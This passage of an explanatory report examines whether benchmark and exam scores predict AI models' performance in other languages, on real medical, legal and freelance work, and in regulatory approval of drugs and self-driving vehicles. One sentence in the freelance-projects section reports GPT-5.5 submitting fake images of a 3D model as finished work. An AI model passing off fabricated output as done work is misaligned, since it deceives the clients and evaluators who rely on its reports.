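Hong and colleagues compared scores on translated and local questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a translated test ranks models in the same order as a test written in the country itself. The study covered 29 models and five languages: Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. It compared seven sets of native questions with translations of MMLU, the English benchmark of school, university and professional subjects on which MMMLU is based.

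They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models. Leaving ties aside, the formula is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that finish in the same order on both tests, and $D$ is the number that finish in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For the driving models above, agreement between the US and Japan on perception was about −0.2 without the rules and about 0.7 with them.

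In the Nordic and Baltic study, agreement between model rankings ranged from 0.51 to 0.89. The 29 models form 406 pairs, of which about 307 kept their order at the lowest agreement and about 384 at the highest.

| Native test | Rank agreement with translated MMLU | Top five models in common | Extra variation explained | Evidence that the translated score adds information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and health licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 | 12.8 points | Robust |
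| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 | 2.4 points | Robust |
| Lithuanian exams | 0.87 | 5 | 7.6 points | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 | 4.1 points | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 3 | 0.9 points | Marginal |
| A second, smaller set of Estonian exams | 0.72 | 3 | 5.9 points | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3 | 3.5 points | None |

The last two columns deal with a weakness of rank agreement. A large, capable model tends to beat a small one on almost any test, so two tests with little in common can still rank models in the same order. Similarly, a spelling test and a geography test would rank a group of adults and young children in much the same order.

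Thellmann and colleagues therefore first predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language. They then added its translated MMLU score and measured how much the prediction improved. If $y$ is the native score, $s$ the logarithm of the model's size, $b$ the reading score and $x$ the translated score, the two predictions are

$$\hat{y} = a_0 + a_1 s + a_2 b$$

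$$\hat{y} = c_0 + c_1 s + c_2 b + c_3 x$$

The extra variation explained is the difference in $R^2$ between the two predictions, where $R^2$ is the share of variation in native scores that a prediction accounts for. If $c_3$ is positive and the improvement is too large to be due to chance, the translated test is useful even for choosing between two models of the same size that read the language equally well.

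Models' scores on a translated test showed an agreement of 0.82 with their scores on Denmark's citizenship and residence tests, but model size and ability to read Danish accounted for nearly all of what the translated test could predict. Adding the translated score to those two factors explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in the Danish scores, and this effect lost statistical significance when any one of three model families was excluded.

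A small improvement can also mean that little was left to explain. For the Estonian school exams, size and reading ability already accounted for 95.4% of the variation. The translated score explained 2.4 of the remaining 4.6 percentage points, or about half.

Size is only a rough measure of a model's general strength, since a well-trained small model can beat a poorly trained large one. The translated score might just be correcting for this imprecision. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, also controlling for each model's score on the original English questions. The translated score still helped to predict six of the seven native scores. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because 29 models is a small sample for this kind of analysis, but the broad pattern held.

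### Where the results carried over

The Swedish exams are the best evidence that a score can carry over between countries. They include questions from the licensing exams for physicians, dentists, pharmacists and audiologists, as well as the university entrance exam. Only about 14% of the questions depend on cultural or regional knowledge. The same five models scored highest on the translated test and the Swedish exams. The translated test also improved prediction for the Swedish exams by 12.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 25.3), more than for any other native test.

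This fits the Korean result that models scored similarly on translated medical questions and local medical exams. The two studies used different models, languages and methods, which makes their agreement more convincing. But the Swedish set mixes the health exams with the entrance exam, so its result may not apply equally to each profession. A good overall prediction could also hide a weak section, as with pharmacy law in Korea.

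The test of facts about Sweden is at the other extreme. About 98% of its questions depend on local knowledge, such as Swedish personalities and events, and the translated score added no clear information. It was also the only test in which models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Either difference could have lowered the agreement, and Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would help to do so.

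Results sometimes carried over even to tests with local content. The Norwegian quiz covers the country's culture, geography and current affairs, but the translated score still predicted results on it. Models that have learned more about the world may also have learned more about Norway. The researchers conclude that the overlap between two tests' subjects matters more than the share of local questions.

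Three annotators judged whether questions were local, using 100 native questions in each language. They were unanimous on 91% of the Estonian questions but only 65% of the Norwegian ones. The researchers used an AI model to label the rest, and it agreed with the human majority on about 91% of the questions the annotators had judged. This uncertainty affects the estimated shares of local questions, but not the rankings or predictions, which use total scores.

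The 29 models ranged from fewer than 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, which makes it easy to put most pairs in the right order. The high figures are therefore a less reliable guide for a hospital choosing between two leading models, which would be much closer in ability. A translated test could rank those two little better than chance.

The study also compared rankings and predictions, not pass marks, so a model well above a pass mark on the translated questions could still fail the Swedish exam.

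## AI models that pass exams and then do the work

An AI model's score on a Swedish or Korean licensing exam may carry over well to other exams on the same subject. Hospitals and law firms need to know whether it also carries over to the job in the same country, where the laws, language and diseases are the same and only the task changes.

### Why a pass is better evidence about a person

An exam can be short because its designers can assume a lot about the candidates. Someone who sits a medical licensing exam has usually spent years at medical school and examined patients under supervision. The designers don't need to check whether candidates would notice that half of a file belongs to a different patient, since nearly everyone who gets that far would. They can use the questions to test medical knowledge, which varies more between candidates.

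People also tend to gain knowledge and practical skill from the same training. A student who learned the right dose of a drug probably also learned to ask patients about allergies, so a correct answer about the dose is indirect evidence of skills the exam doesn't test. This may partly explain why patients of high-scoring doctors die slightly less often.

A language model can learn the dose from text without learning the other skills. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) point out that the designers of the American medical licensing exam refined it over decades by observing people, and that there is no compelling reason to assume it serves the same purpose for models. Still, 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years tested them on public benchmarks made from medical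 exams.

Designers also choose questions with human limits in mind. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam. It is taken without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models make more mistakes.

A model may also have seen the questions during training. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) describes how Narayanan and Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 programming problems from the website Codeforces. It regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems they tried from after that date. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Wang, Ma and Yu (2026) found that medical benchmarks often do nothing to reduce this risk.

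New questions stop a model from passing an exam with memorised answers, but a model can answer them correctly and still do the job badly. A model can also do poorly on an exam and still be useful, because a tool doesn't need all of a doctor's abilities. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that many health AI systems with accurate results on past data failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores helped patients. It recommends using benchmarks to find promising models, but not to justify deploying them.

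### Exam questions and patients' notes

Alaa and colleagues tested whether models that do well on exam questions also do well on real medical records. They took the questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark based on the American licensing exam, and the records from a large academic medical centre. The correct answer to each question was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found 10 patients whose doctors had named that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section of their notes. When working from the notes, the models had no list of options to choose from.

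| Model | Exam questions | Patients' notes | Notes matched to questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the notes than on the exam, and the exam scores did not predict which would do best on the notes. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam and first on the notes. Of the 21 pairs of models, nine finished in the same order on both and 11 in opposite orders, with one tie. Six of the nine matching pairs included Orpomed, which came last both times.

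The researchers also conclude that a correct exam answer barely improved a model's chances with similar patients, because the last column is only slightly higher than the one before it. This comparison understates the difference, because the overall figure already includes the patients in the last column. A fairer comparison is with patients matched to questions the model got wrong. If every question had the same number of notes, Orpomed was right for only about 11% of those patients ((0.24 − 0.49 × 0.38) ÷ 0.51), compared with 38% of the patients matched to questions it got right. The corresponding figures are about 18% and 49% for JSL MedLlama, and 26% and 29% for GPT-4.

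For some models, the exam helped to show which kinds of case they could handle, but it didn't show which model to choose.

Some of the drop in scores probably has little to do with medical knowledge. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes. All the models did worse on MedQA when the researchers added more answer options, so the notes would have been harder because they had no options. The notes also contained many more medical concepts than the exam questions, including a lot of irrelevant detail. That is a fair part of the test, since doctors have to cope with it too.

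The matching was also rough, since two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to find similar cases. Their scoring treats the doctor's decision as correct, so a model could lose marks for disagreeing with a doctor who was wrong.

### When members of the public consult a model

A model can do well on its own and still be of little help to the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run in late summer and autumn 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed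 the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Participants imagined they were the patient. One group consulted GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

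The drop from 94.9% suggests that the models did not always get the information they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out part of it. The models' answers were sometimes at fault too. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

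The second drop happened because participants did not pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions.

The control group's odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Using a model made no significant difference to the choice of what to do. About 43% of all answers to that question were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The models themselves were part of the problem, because even without users they chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases.

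Exam questions would not have predicted these results. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. But in several cases a model scored more than 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer. Replacing the participants with other language models did not predict the results either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

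The models in the trial are now two years old and much weaker than current ones. A newer model that asked better questions might avoid many of these failures. The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to press for a clear answer. But better exam scores alone would not solve the problem, since these models could already identify nearly all the relevant conditions.

Professionals can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

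### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

OpenAI announced at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) put the score at about 297 out of 400, well above the pass mark in every state that uses the Uniform Bar Examination. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the dispute over its percentile shows how much the comparison group can change what a score seems to mean.

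Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, compared the same result with four groups of candidates.

| Comparison group | Percentile on the whole exam | Percentile on the written part |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took a February exam in Illinois | About 90th | About 69th |
| Everyone who took a July exam in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 15th |

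GPT-4's answers were the same in every comparison, but February candidates are easier to beat than July candidates because most of them are retaking the exam after failing in July. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeaters. A typical candidate scored about 264 in a February exam, compared with about 282 in a July one.

The last row is calculated from the row above it. Martínez estimated that 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and that 62% score below GPT-4. So of every 100 candidates, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69 (about 45%) score below GPT-4. The paper's abstract gives 48%, the figure in its conversion table for a score of 300.

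Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called the 90th percentile conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, when students may have been better prepared. These are arguments for a higher percentile whichever group GPT-4 is compared with, but they don't justify choosing February candidates. Both sides agreed that the percentile was hard to calculate, since the organisation behind the exam does not publish the distribution of scores.

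The essay score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got 75.6% correct, almost the same as the original 75.7%. But some of the original researchers graded the essays themselves, without the official grading guide. They were lawyers but did not report any training as bar exam graders.

Even the multiple-choice score depended on the instructions. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of questions correctly when Martínez simply asked it to answer, and 79.5% when the instructions included sample questions with explanations. Those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among candidates who passed. Human candidates all get the same instructions, so their percentiles don't vary for this reason.

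None of the percentiles measure how well GPT-4 would have done legal work. Martínez adds that the exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that little of lawyers' work resembles its multiple-choice questions. A client who wanted to break a lease in Ohio, for example, would need someone who knew Ohio law.

### Paid freelance projects

Researchers can also test models on the work itself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from experienced freelancers. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, any files needed, and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100. The median price was $200.

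An AI agent, a model that can use a computer to carry out a task, gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best rates have risen quickly.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
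|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from an update by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes that update. Anthropic published the November figure in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

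In October 2025, the best agent could therefore complete about six of these 240 projects. Thirteen months later, the best rate was equivalent to about 99. Models' scores on medical licensing exams could hardly have shown this improvement, because they were already nearly perfect in October 2025.

Part of the increase came from improvements in how the models were set up to work. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5, because it cost more to run, and $50 for the other models. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but its rate would still have been 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22.

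The 41.3% is for Fable 5.2 at high effort, a setting that makes the model do more work on each task. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reports that the model is very expensive at full power and less effective at medium and low effort. A firm that chose a cheaper setting could expect fewer acceptable projects.

Evaluators in the original study agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judging was reliable, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²).

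Human evaluators are still better than AI judges. In the July update, AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's rate nearly threefold, although they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model and checking its shape.

A low automation rate does not mean that an agent is worse than a typical freelancer, because the professional's work counts as successful by definition and each freelancer worked in their own speciality. A good architect, for example, would probably fail most of the animation projects.

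The index also leaves out work that requires talking to people, which is much of what doctors and lawyers do, so it cannot show whether a medical or bar exam predicts performance in those jobs.

Employers may also want more than acceptable results on separate projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

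### How benchmark designers support their claims

Designers of AI benchmarks often give little evidence that their tests measure what they are supposed to. For the review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language technology conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read the papers and excluded 77.

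Of the 445 papers that remained, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure. Nearly half of these definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a definition that most researchers would accept.

Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design better captured users' intentions. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so many published differences could be due to chance.

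These percentages are approximate. Second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reuse of earlier benchmarks and human exams is probably more common than the 38.2% given in the review's recommendations. The review's results section gives 42.6% for earlier benchmarks alone and 38.2% for "human exams and other pre-existing sources", so the combined figure must be at least 42.6%.

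### What a general factor can support

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Kearns cites an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmark scores. If one general factor accounts for much of the difference between models, an exam score could predict how well a model does useful work even when the exam is nothing like the job.

Fable 5.2 supports this argument. LeMagIT reports that it put Anthropic back at the top of the model rankings, and its rate on the freelance projects was almost twice that of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. A firm that had picked the model with the best general scores would also have picked the one that did best of the three on the freelance projects.

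Combining many benchmarks can also give a better estimate of a model's ability than any single one, since some of their errors cancel out. But averaging does not remove errors the benchmarks share. If they all supply the relevant facts and require a short answer, adding more of the same kind will not show whether a model can get those facts from a worried patient.

Kearns found that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for model size, which has no close equivalent in people. His alternative method treats size as one cause of a model's abilities, and those abilities as the cause of its scores, with some error. It removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than a method based on size and performance trends. A factor that mostly reflects size can still be useful for forecasting, because larger models are often better at real work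 too, but it is weaker evidence that an exam measures a particular skill such as legal reasoning.

As with the translated tests, the factor is less useful for choosing between models of similar strength. Suppose exam scores and work quality correlate at 0.73 across all models, and a hospital considers only the leading ones, whose scores vary 30% as much. By the formula used earlier for candidates who passed an exam, the correlation among those models would be only about 0.31. This may be one reason the exam failed to rank the seven models that Alaa and colleagues tested, several of which seem to be variants of Llama.

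Roig found a similar problem with office tasks. He tested 35 model configurations on jobs such as searching files and analysing databases, changing the details each time so the models could not have memorised the answers. Standard benchmark rankings predicted the results poorly, and newer versions of Llama and Qwen did not always beat older ones. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which developed the test as an alternative to standard benchmarks.

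Even a perfect ranking of models would not show how much work each one can do, just as a perfect ranking of candidates would not show which of them reach a pass mark. An employer that needs nine acceptable results out of ten would have to measure how often a model succeeds at the kind of work that employer does.

A more direct test would record models' scores on one profession's exam, then give the models a sample of that profession's real work. Clients or senior colleagues could judge the work without knowing which model produced it. Including people who had passed the exam would show whether models do worse work than people with the same scores.

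## How authorities decide whether to accept a result from elsewhere

Authorities can rarely test everything that arrives from abroad this directly, so they have to decide which foreign results to accept and which to check again locally. Drug regulators have had written rules for this since 1998. The rules for driverless cars and AI models are much newer.

### Medicines and bridging studies

A company that has tested a drug on thousands of Americans may want to sell it in Japan. *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), usually called E5, is a guideline on how much of the American evidence Japan can use. It comes from ICH, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards.

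Pharma Focus Asia's *The Role of ICH-E5* describes three steps. The regulator first checks that the foreign data are complete. It then judges how much the drug's effects are likely to vary between populations. Finally, it decides whether it needs a bridging study, a small local trial that shows whether the foreign results apply.

"Ethnic factors" here include genes, age and weight, as well as diet and medical practice. A drug is more likely to need a bridging study if the harmful dose is close to the effective one, or if the body breaks the drug down with a single enzyme that varies between people.

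Japan accepted foreign evidence for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin but set a lower maximum dose, much as a licensing board might accept a foreign exam but apply a different pass mark. In Japan's bridging trial, just over 100 patients took a placebo or one of six doses for six weeks. Higher doses lowered cholesterol more, as they did in Western patients. But according to the drug's US label, Asian volunteers had about twice as much of it in their blood as white volunteers did after the same dose. Japan set the maximum at 20 mg, half the American limit.

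A bridging study can be small because it measures something that changes quickly in most patients, but its small size makes it a poor way to find rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 100 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The regulator still depends on the larger foreign trials and on reports from local doctors after approval to detect rare harms.

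### Three ways to approve a vehicle

Vehicle authorities differ in who judges safety first and whether this happens before or after the vehicle reaches the road.

| | Who judges safety first | Standard | What a new place requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national authority, before the vehicle goes on sale | European technical rules or, for new technology, at least equivalent safety | Nothing more after a full approval, but each country decides whether to recognise a provisional one |
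| United States | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles | Federal vehicle standards | No new federal test, though some states require permits for driverless cars |
| Great Britain, for self-driving vehicles | The government, before it authorises them | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | The vehicle has to drive safely and legally on British roads |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard as the safety of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reckless. Suppose such people do 10% of driving and crash ten times as often per kilometre as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times that of careful drivers, so a system that only matched the average would crash nearly twice as often as the standard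 allows. A foreign study that compares a system with average drivers is therefore not enough to show that the system meets the British standard.

The United Nations is trying to make the evidence more uniform. In June 2026, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum had adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The first of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries that apply a UN regulation generally accept each other's approvals under it.

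The second text, a global technical regulation, gives countries such as the US common requirements to build into their own law, but does not oblige them to accept foreign approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers have to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. They also have to write a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. Authorities can therefore take local conditions into account, but two of them could read the same safety case and disagree.

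A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the countries concerned, so in early December 2026 Regulation 185 had been adopted but was not yet in force. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the new rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are not a "definitive validation of this technology".

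### Tesla's system after its Dutch approval

Tesla's driver-assistance system is already a test case for how European countries treat each other's decisions. The system, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now Tesla Assisted Driving, steers, brakes and accelerates. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and remain responsible.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD Supervised, for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reported that the approval fell under an existing UN regulation on driver assistance and that other EU countries could choose to recognise it. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that Tesla had to show that the features that did not fit existing rules were at least as safe as what those rules allowed.

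According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe and compared test cars that had it with recent Teslas that did not. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, reviewed the company's statistics, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Its testing took more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads and in varied weather.

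American results could not have replaced this work. RDW warns that American and European Teslas run different software, so the two versions of the system are not directly comparable. The European comparison also has a weakness, because the cars with the system were test vehicles, whose drivers may have supervised it more carefully than ordinary owners would.

After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. It announced that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That distance may include driving with the system switched off, and it is too short to reveal much about deaths. If human drivers have five fatal crashes per billion kilometres, a system twice as dangerous would average 0.24 fatal crashes in 24 million kilometres and have a 79% chance of none.

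### What Finland checked again

Finland concentrated on situations where Finnish conditions could make the Dutch result misleading, rather than repeating the Dutch tests. Traficom had let Tesla's own drivers try the system on Finnish roads for several years, and its overall view was positive.

- **Slippery roads.** If the car slides, the driver first has to grip a steering wheel that may already be turning. At 100 km/h, a car covers 28 metres in each extra second.
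- **Overtaking.** Many Finnish highways have two-way traffic, with bends and hills that hide oncoming cars. Tesla's own manual warns that the system does not work optimally on very curved roads, but the system still overtakes there.
- **Speeding.** Drivers could set the system to go up to 50% above the speed limit it detected, which would allow 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. Tesla argued that the system sometimes misreads limits and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom accepted that the setting gave useful flexibility but noted that it also made deliberate speeding possible.

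Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November. A week earlier, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that RDW had approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the car may exceed the speed limit across Europe from 50% to 10%, or to 88 km/h on an 80 km/h road. The margin also resets to zero whenever the car restarts, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). These changes reduce speeding but do not help on ice or blind bends. Traficom warned that snow, slush and dirt could interfere with the system, and suggested that drivers learn to use it in the weeks before the hardest winter conditions.

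Estonia put more weight on the driver's responsibility. In Estonian World's *Estonia approves Tesla’s self-driving system for its roads*, an official describes the system as driver assistance and says the driver is responsible for everything the car does. That settles who is liable, but it doesn't show that people can watch the road attentively for hours while the car drives.

American evidence raises doubts about Tesla's driver monitoring. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the federal regulator whether it works. But if American safety results do not carry over to Europe because the software differs, evidence of American failures may not carry over either. Europe needs its own data on how ordinary owners behave after months of use.

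The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) asked ministers not to recognise the approval until such evidence was public, and asked who would investigate a serious crash. At a meeting in July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would monitor the system in countries that adopt its approval. RDW replied that if a situation arose in one of them, it would contact that country's authorities to discuss it. Denmark had recognised the approval in June, and its motoring association, FDM, reported a serious error in the system's behaviour.

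Outsiders cannot easily judge these disagreements. Popa reports that Tesla asked for the European safety file to stay sealed, and RDW says it cannot always share details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. ETSC points to a Reuters report that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. RDW maintains that it verified the data and did not rely on Tesla alone. That may be true, but other countries have to take much of it on trust.

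A vote would settle the matter for the whole EU. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Mannes and Roy, 2026). If the vote fails, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals based on it end too. Prior (2026) counted 12 countries on Tesla's side after Italy's endorsement in November. Three more would bring the total to 15 but might not meet the population requirement. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the meeting had moved to 15 December.

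### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, expanded in the United States without having to pass a new federal test for each city. Problems therefore tend to be discovered after the cars arrive.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, so Waymo was already subject to this rule before it began operating in Austin, Texas. But according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* from NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

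The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials had counted at least three more incidents after the update. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how the car then asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active, and went on to pass the bus illegally. A test of the car's software alone might have missed this failure, because the decision also involved the remote assistant.

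Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that the regulator was examining whether the update was adequate, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, counts 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

These figures do not show that Waymo's cars drive worse in Austin. The cars may meet more school buses there, or the schools may be better at recording violations. Nobody can calculate a violation rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

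Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time. To be 95% confident that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. The company and the Austin school district have been working together to collect data on buses. This resembles a bridging study, except that it began after the cars were carrying passengers.

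Other countries would need different checks. Electrek reported in April 2026 that Waymo was preparing to operate in London. British drivers have no general duty to stop for school buses, so Waymo's record with them in Texas would be a poor guide to how well its cars follow the rules in London. But the cars would have to stop there for school crossing patrols and for pedestrians on zebra crossings.

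### Joint tests of AI models

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. Before one institute can rely on another's result, both need to know whether they would get the same result from the same test.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, reading comprehension and general academic knowledge, the last in 14 languages. The institutes recognised that the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. They wanted to learn how to run a test together, so they met weekly and documented each team's choices.

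Such choices can change a score considerably. In the Korean licensing exams described earlier, one model's score halved when the instructions were in Korean instead of English, because the model answered in the wrong format. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, concluded from the network's first exercise that multilingual testing was feasible but that the institutes needed consistent methods.

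A second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined whether results change with language. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduces the project. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multilingual LLM Evaluations of 6,000 Prompts Advance Global Model Safety* reports that the models' behaviour varied substantially between languages, as did the reliability of the evaluators who judged their answers. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia and Japan independently ran them in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese to check whether the computing set-up affected the results.

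Korea AISI lists three problems from this exercise: grading is inherently subjective, translations are imperfect, and automatic evaluation has limits. Each can make results differ between languages even if the model behaves identically. For example, a dangerous request may be translated so clumsily that the model misunderstands it and gives a harmless answer. The model would then look safer in that language than it is.

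An unreliable automatic judge can have a similar effect. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are acceptable in both English and Malay. In English, the judge approves 98% of the acceptable answers and 5% of the unacceptable ones. In Malay, it approves 85% and 20%. The model's measured score would be

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 88.7\%$$

in English and

$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 78.5\%$$

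in Malay. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

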